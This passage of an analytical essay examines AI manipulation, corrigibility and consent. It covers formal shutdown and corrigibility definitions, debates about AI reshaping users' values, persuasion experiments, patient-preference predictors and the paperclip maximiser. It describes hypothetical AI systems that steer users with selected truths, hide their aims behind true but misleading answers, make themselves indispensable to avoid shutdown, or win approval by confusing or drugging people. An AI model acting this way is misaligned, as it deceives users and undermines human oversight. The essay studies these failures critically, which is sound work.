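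The fifth account concerns intent. A doctor who tells a patient the truth about his scan does not manipulate him, even if she foresees that it will make him give up smoking. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the review, has proposed that an AI system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Human advisers often fail the third condition because they cannot foresee the effect of their words. Ana's system comes close to meeting the first three whatever it sends, so whether it counts as intending her answer depends almost entirely on whether it benefits from that answer. If it does, the definition may count it as intending a yes even when it was only trying to describe the trial fairly.

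A sharper test would check how the system's choice depends on its predictions. Carroll and colleagues describe a related idea from Zachary Kenton and others, who define an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose engineers could swap the two predictions inside Ana's system, so that it predicted a yes with probability 0.9 for the opening about the nurses. If it then switched to that opening, it had been choosing its words to get a yes, and if it didn't, it had some other reason.

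This test would require reliable access to the system's predictions, which may be hard to find. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI's ontology might not separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, so its planning might not look like an attempt to influence anyone's mind. The test also has to allow for good teaching. A teacher who rewords an explanation that her pupils do not follow chooses her words for their effect, but the effect she wants is understanding. Ana's system could also be aiming for understanding, and engineers would have to distinguish that from aiming for a yes.

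### Formal definitions

Carroll and colleagues discuss four things that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain why each is difficult, but they do not offer their own definition. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so would increase its reward. For example, a recommender system rewarded for each click may earn more reward later by making its users' tastes more predictable now. But a system may never act on an incentive, and one without any incentive could manipulate somebody by accident.

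Judging whether influence harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared without it. Their earlier state is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and a news service ought to change their beliefs. For a recommender system, the baseline could be posts in random order, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this choice, but a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would then count as manipulative.

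Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The first question seems the better safeguard, because a system that changes someone may also change what they approve of.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do not try to define manipulation. They define conditions under which a person can reliably shut a system down, using the example of a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown, S = 0 that the system shuts down, and U how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as a neutral level. They require

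- obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1;
- vigilance: if E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o], then H = 0, where o is what the human has observed;
- caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

The "do" in the first condition means the system would obey a request even when the human would not normally make one. Vigilance means the human requests a shutdown whenever it would be better for her, given what she has observed. Caution prevents the system from making itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be harmful. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions has expected value at least 0 for the human.

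Vigilance does not identify a fair summary for Ana. If, given what she knows, she would be better off without the scheduling system, vigilance requires that she end the trial with probability 1. None of the three options qualifies, because she keeps the system with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.4. If she would be better off keeping it, all three qualify, including the summary that makes her end the trial 80% of the time, because the definition permits unnecessary shutdowns.

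Carey and Everitt admit that their conditions allow some kinds of manipulation. A system could still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, provided it also did enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilance and caution also depend on the human's true utility, and if engineers knew that, they could build a system to maximise it instead.

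Another of their examples shows that a user can get a good outcome without having control. A chatbot manipulates its user's instruction, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. She gets the right result only because the chatbot has judged her wishes correctly. If she only wanted it to obey her, it would fail her completely.

One method, causal indifference, makes an agent plan as if its actions could not affect which instruction it receives. Ana's system would then write its summary as if her answer were already fixed. Like the coin, this removes the motive to steer her, but it gives the system no reason to inform her properly.

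In the more recent paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives, including deference, truthfulness and low impact, and ranks them so that a lower one cannot outweigh a higher one. He proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game about an off switch. Truthfulness would not decide between Ana's two summaries, though, because every sentence in both is true.

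Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tried to measure corrigibility directly, starting with power. A person has power over something if her values affect it through her actions. His example is a queen, Alice, who gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, the average value of her meal is 70. If her orders came from randomly chosen tastes instead of her own, the average would be about 13. The difference, about 57, is her power over her diet. But if the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, she always gets pizza and her power is zero.

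Harms then defines the corrigibility of a policy π as

empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Empowerment is how much π increases the person's expected power compared with π₀, the policy of doing nothing. V stands for her values, and "sim" measures how similar the probabilities of those values are under the two policies, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. This second factor is meant to stop an AI from empowering people by changing what they want.

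Ana's case shows a gap in this. Suppose her answer reveals whether she cares more about the time saved or about the nurses' say, and silence counts as doing nothing. A simple measure of similarity takes the smaller of each answer's probabilities after the summary and after silence, then adds these up. Opening with the time saved then scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and opening with the nurses scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The draw that opens with the time saved in two cases out of seven scores 1, the maximum, because its overall probabilities match those of silence. Yet every manager in the draw still receives one of the same two summaries.

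Harms acknowledged other problems with the similarity term, which would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy if that changed someone's values, and from protecting a person against other manipulators. One reader suggested allowing an ordinary amount of influence for each task, so that an AI teaching philosophy could influence a pupil about as much as typical teaching does. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use up the allowance in harmful ways.

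Harms later found a worse flaw in the definition of power. It subtracts the value of a comparison case, so an agent can raise its score by doing terrible things in that case. People's actions match their values in the comparison case, as they usually do in real life, so the agent would do the same things once people were using it. Harms now treats the formula as a cautionary tale, though he still considers corrigibility a promising goal.

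### The valet and the billionaire

The formal definitions all seem to need information about what people value, whether as Carey and Everitt's U, Harms's V or a view about harm. Armstrong argued in 2018 that any strong form of corrigibility would need this information. He imagined an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photograph albums. The billionaire has no time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting flattering pictures of him on top. It would be much better to bring a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire which qualities he wants to reward.

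In Armstrong's harder versions of the case, the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. It is not obvious whether the valet should coax him, or whether he may use manipulative techniques if nothing else would bring out the truth. The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but have a false picture of what he was like then. The valet must choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was or as he imagines he was. If the billionaire instead asks what makes a good charity, the valet can shape his values as well as his decision.

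Armstrong argues that forbidding particular methods, such as threats, lies and emotional abuse, is pointless if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. He concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, meaning how the person's resulting beliefs and values compare with some ideal. Even if a range of outcomes is acceptable, the AI must do most of the work of finding out what people value, and it could then pursue those values directly.

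Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report on the diamond in the vault, disagreed in the comments. He suggested asking the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?", which he hoped would replace a blurry distinction with a sharp one. If the AI admits that it wants to change his values, he can tell it not to, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it hides its purpose, he can ask further questions and look for inconsistencies. To stay consistent, the AI would have to tell an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more blatant failure than a biased choice of photographs.

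Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also thought that motive mattered. An AI might encourage the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, or because that makes the AI's own task easier. Shah would accept the first motive but not the second, even though the billionaire might hear the same words in both cases.

Armstrong thought Christiano's test improved on earlier versions of corrigibility, but pointed out that true answers can mislead. A scheming valet could reply that he was trying to "allow you to write your will to the best of your abilities", and this could be true. Christiano's further questions might expose him, but a system that could predict how well each answer would satisfy the questioner could also predict which true answers would end the questioning.

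Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, described a system with nothing to hide. It tells the user that he may have the wrong values and offers to explain the arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased towards certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. This adviser would pass Christiano's test, yet a user who questions it for as long as he likes and gets only honest answers may still end up with a false moral belief.

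The two also discussed which version of the user the AI should obey. Christiano had hoped that an imperfectly corrigible AI would help people correct its remaining flaws. Dai replied that if the AI serves the user as he was before the conversation, nothing returns it to his original values after it has changed them by mistake. If it serves him as he is now, it can change the values it is meant to serve. Christiano chose the present user and wanted the AI to change people's values only in ways they want. Dai answered that many people have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies may determine how they change.

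Christiano accepted that these were open problems but thought them less urgent than building an AI that is trying to help. He also suggested that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over recent centuries may have altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. This is a fair challenge to the view that only AI threatens our values. However, no single author chose each sentence people heard during those changes, and people could argue about them among themselves, whereas Dai expected superintelligent systems to mediate most conversations between people.

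Dai's adviser does not seem to manipulate anyone, since it is as honest and well-meaning as a teacher who is mistaken. But if billions of people consulted it, the result might be about as bad as systematic manipulation. An AI could therefore apply the concept of manipulation perfectly and still lead people permanently astray, unless it was also good at moral reasoning.

### Anthropic's disclosure test

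Claude's constitution defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotions when this is accurate and relevant. Anthropic concedes that the boundary is complicated and will matter more as AI systems gain larger advantages over people in knowledge and reasoning. As a rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

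This test works well in many ordinary cases. Someone who learned that a chatbot had praised her to keep her talking would probably be annoyed. The test also permits some influence that a stricter rule would forbid. Anthropic discusses a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not say that nothing could have helped if that is false, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that grief reflects how much the person cared. Claude chooses what to emphasise partly for its effect on the person's feelings, and few people would resent that if they knew.

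But a speaker who can predict replies can also predict reactions to a disclosure. Ana's system could tell her that it began with the time saved because that was the main purpose of the trial, or because this opening made her 4.5 times as likely to say yes as the other one would have. Both explanations might be true, but she would probably accept the first more readily. The test does not specify which disclosure to imagine, so a system could imagine the gentler one in order to pass.

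Her reaction may also depend on when she learns of the influence. Before reading the summary, she might object to a system that chooses its words to get her to agree. Six months later, once she is used to the time it saves and persuaded that the nurses have adapted, she might be grateful. The influence would then have helped produce the approval that seems to excuse it. A system's own comfort is no more reliable, because a system with a distorted concept of manipulation may be comfortable with what it does.

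Taking these choices away from the system would improve the test. Its developers could require every disclosure to list the alternatives the system had considered and their predicted effects. They could then show the list to people outside the conversation, or ask users beforehand which kinds of influence they accept. The system might still predict the reactions, but it would have much less control over them. This would require the system to report its predictions honestly, and would be far too slow for every message, though auditors could check a sample. Anthropic's version has the advantage that Claude can apply it during any conversation, and Anthropic presents it as a warning sign, not a definition.

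### How persuasive current systems are

No existing system is known to predict replies as exactly as Ana's, although researchers have begun to study how well models predict individuals' answers. There is much more evidence about how far AI can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, averaging nine minutes, with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

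The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.76 points. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.51 points and Grok-3 by 9.05, though both were probably larger. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o holds a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94 |
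| The model receives an instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| An open model sends the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.32 |
| A commercial model does the same | 0.63 |
| Developers use ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| The model receives information about the listener | 0.43 |

Choosing among draft replies is a crude version of what Ana's system does. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each draft would change the listener's mind, then sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

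Information about the listener made surprisingly little difference, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others also used details such as age, gender and party. The researchers also trained a version of the predicting model on this information. The result is evidence against the idea that current systems persuade mainly by finding each person's weak spots. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because an assistant that has talked with someone every day for years will know far more than a questionnaire reveals.

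The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while psychological strategies such as appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Offering evidence is usually the standard example of respectful persuasion, but few listeners can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and some of the claims were false. The trickery account covers the false claims, but it is less clear whether giving someone more true claims than they can check counts as manipulation.

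These models are now old. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues cited research showing that language models wrote political messages as persuasive as people's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than human experts in written conversation. People may therefore have formed their standards for acceptable influence by dealing with weaker persuaders than the ones they now talk to. But a system can out-persuade experts on average without predicting what a particular listener will say, and the small effect of personalisation suggests that much of today's persuasion doesn't depend on such predictions.

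## Consent when the answer can be predicted

If a system could predict somebody's answer well enough, asking them might seem unnecessary. When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors already have to guess what they would say. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no advance directive, a document setting out what treatment she would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

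In many countries, a relative or other surrogate who decides for such a patient must use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a Patient Preference Predictor, a program that would use large surveys to work out what people of the patient's age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that its predictions would be based on what similar people want rather than on anything particular to the patient. Even if most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, S might want it.

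Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version called the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's emails, social media posts and medical records, and on any answers she had given to questions about treatment. Relatives could add what they knew. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want other people to make the decision, and how strongly she felt about each. It would advise surrogates and doctors rather than replace them. Earp and colleagues want people to decide in advance whether anyone may use a P4 for them. If nobody asked the patient in time, they list options ranging from getting a relative's permission to not using the model at all, but do not choose between them.

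### What saying yes does

A patient's consent to an operation ordinarily has to meet four conditions. The surgeon must give her the relevant information, including the risks and the alternatives. She must understand it. Her decision must be voluntary, so nobody may threaten or deceive her into it. She must have capacity, the ability to weigh the information and reach a decision. If these conditions are met, her consent permits the surgeon to do what would otherwise be a serious assault.

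Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that it is a state of mind, roughly a willing acceptance of what the other person does, and that saying yes is only evidence of it. Others, including Tom Dougherty, think that consent requires an act, such as saying yes or signing a form, which changes what others may do in much the way a promise does. Suppose a woman has decided that her neighbour may borrow her ladder, but hasn't told him. If he takes it, he has her consent on the first view but not on the second.

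On the second view, even a perfect prediction is not consent, because S has not done anything. On the first view, a prediction could show that there was consent only if the person had already made up her mind. S has no current state of mind about tube feeding and may never have thought about it. The P4 estimates what she would decide if she could consider the question, not what she has decided.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* similarly divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. The P4 addresses only the factual question. People have rarely needed to separate the two, because asking was usually the best way to find out what somebody wanted, and the answer also gave permission. A good predictor would separate them, much as the blue cube separated colour from shape for the sorting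 robot.

### How often families are right

Because an unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction of their wishes, researchers describe hypothetical emergencies to people who can still answer, and ask a relative to guess what they said. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly help, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies of dementia, which found a similar median agreement of 71%, with figures ranging from 33% to 100%.

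Even a predictor with a high score may be poor at telling individuals apart. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who knew none of them and always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused, and those five are the patients it matters most to ask.

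*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a working predictor on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. It predicted whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than their partners were. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped to build it, had earlier criticised the P4 proposal. The predictor used simpler machine learning than a language model, but a language model has done about as well on a related task. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients based on real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of each patient's answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

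### Simulating a thousand people

The best evidence about predicting individuals comes from outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to answer as each person would, without seeing the answers it had to predict.

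| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing about a person's life clearly helped, but not with five economic games played for real money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. No simulation that relied on prompting predicted these choices better than guessing the average choice, and the simulated players acted more like calculating economists than the real players did. A life-and-death decision may resemble those games more than an opinion survey, since it also has real consequences.

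Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite an earlier version of this study as showing an accuracy of about 85%, and say a P4 with that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. In the revised version, the simulation based on the interview alone scores 87% on this ratio but gets about three answers in ten wrong. Comparing the ratio with surrogates' 68% accuracy makes the simulation look far better than it is.

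A larger test was more discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to over 500 questions. They compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies, such as whether someone would share a particular article. They scored accuracy by how close the answers were. For example, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, models given no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

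The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than the models that had only demographic facts. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people's answers, compared with 0.15 for those models. That correlation is still weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence. Park and colleagues found that richer information improved their simulations. With only demographic facts, a simulation agreed with a generic simulation more often than with the actual person (75% against 61%). With interviews and surveys, it agreed more often with the person (73% against 64%).

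Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time without any records of individuals. A hospital could use such a system to plan how many beds it will need, because errors about different patients partly cancel out in the total. That does not help a patient who gets the wrong treatment because of one of those errors. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured anything about the individual.

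The difficulty may lie partly in how language models use the information they are given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of the rest, but a small network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, so the choices contained enough information to predict the person fairly well. An early prototype of the P4 has since agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. As the stroke study shows, such a figure means little without knowing how often always guessing the most common answer would have been right.

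### Fifty patients in a thousand

Suppose a future system predicts that each of 1,000 unconscious patients would accept a certain operation, and is right for 95% of them. If surgeons follow it, they operate on 50 people who would have refused. Families who were right 68% of the time would be wrong about 320 of the same patients, mostly by turning down an operation the patient wanted, so the system would be a great improvement. But a program that predicted yes for everybody, with no information about them, would be just as accurate, and both would be wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority.

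If the predictor were 100% accurate, nobody would have an operation that she would have refused. This would remove the strongest practical objection to the predictor, but the surgeons would still not have anyone's consent. Suppose the same 1,000 people were awake in a waiting room, and a surgeon who knew they would all agree sedated them and operated without asking. Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind could say that the patients who had already made up their minds had consented. But the others had not decided, and could reasonably complain that the surgeon had made their decision for them.

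Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without her consent because nobody can ask her, and following her likely wishes is then one of the best remaining ways to respect her. A better predictor improves this substitute for consent but does not justify using it for people who can answer. S could also have signed a document telling her doctors to follow a P4. She would then have consented to a way of making the decision, as people do when they appoint a spouse to decide for them. The four conditions would apply to that choice, so she would have needed to know roughly how often the model was wrong.

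It is also unclear what perfect accuracy would mean for some patients. In Park and colleagues' study, people gave the same answers two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Some of them presumably learned something or changed their minds for a reason. Others may have had no settled preference, in which case there is no right answer for the model to predict.

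Earp and colleagues now say that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, ignoring irrational fears or a passing mood, rather than predict her actual choice. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from agreeing to intravenous drugs when she was well. It seems sensible to give her the drugs once she is unconscious. But relying on her deeper values takes the P4 further from consent. If she were awake and still had capacity, her doctors would have to accept her refusal, even if it conflicted with everything else she valued. It also makes the P4 harder to test, because a wrong prediction of her choice could always count as a correct account of her deeper values.

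### Whether hospitals should use it

The main argument for the predictor is that the alternatives are bad. Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Some patients have no relatives. Others may rely on relatives who are frightened, exhausted and guided by their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study which found that surrogates' values influence their recommendations. A model could at least share the burden. It might also find evidence that the family never saw, such as an old email in which the patient said she would not want to live as a friend's father did after his stroke.

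Some critics say that a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it does not appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a son correctly reports that his father wanted no ventilator, doctors don't ask whether he fully grasps why. This is a good reply, but it works best when the son is repeating something his father told him. His father's statement has some authority that a guess based on shopping habits and old posts lacks.

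Another objection is that patients may care how others reach the decision, as well as what they decide. Someone might accept her sister's honest mistake but hate the thought of a computer searching her messages. Voluntary use answers this objection for people who have considered the matter in advance. It doesn't help with S, and without reading her emails, the model can hardly tell whether she would have wanted it to read them.

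*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, the family can consult it directly, and if there isn't, the model has nothing to learn from. This argument overlooks cases where the evidence is spread over 20 years of correspondence that no family could read in a week. But in those cases it is also hardest to tell whether the model's prediction reflects the patient's own views or repeats what most people say.

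The remaining worries concern how hospitals would use the predictions. A tired family may find it hard to resist a prediction made with high confidence, and relatives who disagree may feel they have to prove it wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea of a predictor. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, though, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records might treat a reasonable suspicion of hospitals as a wish for every possible treatment.

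A predictor seems worth testing as one source of evidence among several, especially for patients with no family. A more promising use may be the one Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested, in which a P4 drafts an advance directive for a person who is still well, and she then corrects and approves it. This would save her some work, and the decision would still be hers, provided she read the draft carefully and didn't just accept it.

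### Offers designed for acceptance

Predicting a conscious person's answer does not by itself make their consent less valid. A man may propose marriage knowing that his girlfriend will say yes, and her consent counts as much as anyone's. Consent is harder to judge when the asker uses the prediction to choose what to offer.

Suppose a hospital is recruiting for a drug trial, and an AI system predicts how each patient will respond. Tom, who has arthritis, would join the trial if he thought surgery was the only alternative, but not if he knew that physiotherapy often works. If the system doesn't tell him about physiotherapy, the information condition for consent isn't met, since doctors have to mention reasonable alternatives. If the hospital instead lengthens the waiting list for physiotherapy so that he will prefer the trial, he knows all his options, but his consent may not be voluntary because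 the hospital has made refusing worse to get it.

The system might do neither of these things. Suppose it can offer ten versions of the trial, which differ in length, number of visits and whether patients take tablets or injections. Each patient has a 30% chance of finding any given version acceptable, independently of the other versions. If the hospital offered everyone the same version, about 300 patients in 1,000 would join. If the system offered each patient a version it correctly predicts they will accept, about 972 would join, because only 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) would reject all ten. Tom has accurate information about his offer and about the treatments outside the trial, he understands it, and nobody has pressured him. If the version he gets suits his life, the system has helped him.

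But it could use the same predictions against him. Suppose the trial pays its volunteers, and the system predicts that Tom would join for £40, while the woman in the next bed would want at least £200. It offers each of them exactly that. Tom's consent still seems valid by the four conditions, at least if the hospital need not tell him what others receive. The problem is better described as unfairness. A person who might say no usually has some bargaining power, because the asker has to offer enough to be fairly sure of a yes. An asker who can predict the answer exactly never has to offer more than the minimum that person will accept.

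A hospital can also learn from refusals. If 700 of 1,000 patients turn down a trial, the hospital has a reason to ask what is wrong with the trial, and it loses that reason when nearly everyone accepts a tailored offer. It could guard against both problems by fixing the options and the payment before consulting any predictions, or by having someone with no stake in the result choose them.

### Servants built to be willing

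In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, diners meet an animal bred to want to be eaten and able to say so. Philosophers have discussed a less gruesome version, in which a company builds a household robot with feelings and interests and designs it to want nothing more than to clean. The company asks the robot whether it is willing to clean for as long as it lasts, and the robot says yes. Nobody knows whether machines will ever have feelings, but the case is worth considering because the company has produced the robot's answer as well as predicted it.

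The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that building such robots need not wrong them. The robot did not exist before it had these desires, so the company did not override any earlier wishes. People do not choose the genes and upbringing that shape their desires either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. They think designers who create a being with the moral standing of a person should give it self-respect and the freedom to question the values they gave it. Adam Bales argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy.

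The robot may meet all four conditions of consent. It can know everything about the work, understand it and weigh it against other ways of living. Voluntariness is the most doubtful condition, but we usually test for it by checking for threats, lies or pressure on somebody who already has wishes, and there are none here. We could extend the condition to rule out any preference that the asker created. This would also cast doubt on the consent of a daughter whose parents raised her to love the family bakery, and who now agrees to run it. Her parents could not fix the outcome, however. She met people with other ideas, and many children in her position leave.

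The robot's case differs mainly in how much control the company has over the answer. If the company could have designed the robot to agree to anything, including its own destruction, then it learns nothing from the robot's agreement to clean about whether the arrangement is good for the robot. The robot's answer also doesn't limit what the company may do in the way that a patient's answer limits what a surgeon may do. One could say that the robot's consent is invalid because consent has a fifth condition, that the preference must not come from the asker, or equally that the consent is valid but doesn't justify much. Past usage doesn't settle which description is right, because no one asking for consent has ever had this much control over the answer.

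It is probably more useful to ask about what consent normally protects, including whether the robot's life goes well by some standard other than its own approval, whether it could come to want something else, and whether the company would let it stop if it did. Anthropic accepts a related point in its constitution for Claude, where it says that it does not treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped to produce that endorsement. A refusal would be better evidence, since the designers were trying to avoid it.

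## The paperclip maximiser and how precise a concept must be

Nobody was looking for most of the hard cases described so far. Ventilators confused people about death as a side effect, and the blue cube happened to arrive on the conveyor belt. But an AI system that searches many possibilities for whatever best fits a description may find hard cases much more often, because very unusual options sometimes fit best.

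Yudkowsky has used this point to argue that some simple-looking goals are almost impossible to give a machine. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk usually use it to show that a harmless-sounding goal could be disastrous, since a powerful enough AI would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. But Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky also thinks nobody could build this machine even if they tried.

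Suppose a designer wants a universe full of paperclips and teaches an AI what a paperclip is by showing it thousands of ordinary ones. The AI then looks for the design that lets it make the most paperclips. Smaller paperclips use less metal, so the best design might be a hook of a few hundred atoms, far too small to hold any paper. The hook might fit the AI's concept of a paperclip but not the designer's, in which case the AI would fill the universe with objects she doesn't consider paperclips.

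*Edge instantiation*, a reference article on this problem, describes an earlier example in which the researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. It could do this without being malicious or careless because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed, maximising one feature tends to push any feature left out of the goal to an extreme. This goal leaves out the size of the smiles, so the AI would make them as small as possible to fit in more of them.

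Yudkowsky argues that having the AI show people each design and ask whether it is a paperclip would not solve the problem, because the AI would then need concepts of "ask", "us" and "say yes", which have boundary cases too. For example, the AI might word the question so that nobody understands it, put it to people it had drugged, or count an absent-minded nod as a yes. An AI that may make only what people approve has as much reason to look for easy ways to get approval as it had to look for paperclips that are easy to make.

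### Searching more options

Suppose an AI must raise money for a charity by honest means. It considers only plans that pass its own test for honesty, but people would call one in 10,000 of these dishonest. If such errors occur at random, the chance that *n* plans include at least one dishonest plan is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which rises as the AI searches through more plans.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one is dishonest |
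|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The AI can find a dishonest plan without choosing it. If dishonest plans raise no more money than honest ones, the AI will choose a dishonest plan only once in 10,000 decisions, however many plans it considers. But if dishonest plans always raise the most, the AI will choose one whenever it finds one, so the chance of finding one given in the table is also the chance of choosing one. The paperclip maximiser is close to this worst case, because the tiny hooks beat ordinary paperclips on what it is trying to increase.

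In the worst case, the precision a concept needs grows in proportion to the number of plans the AI considers. To keep the risk at 1% while considering 100,000 plans, the AI could wrongly approve only about one plan in 10 million.

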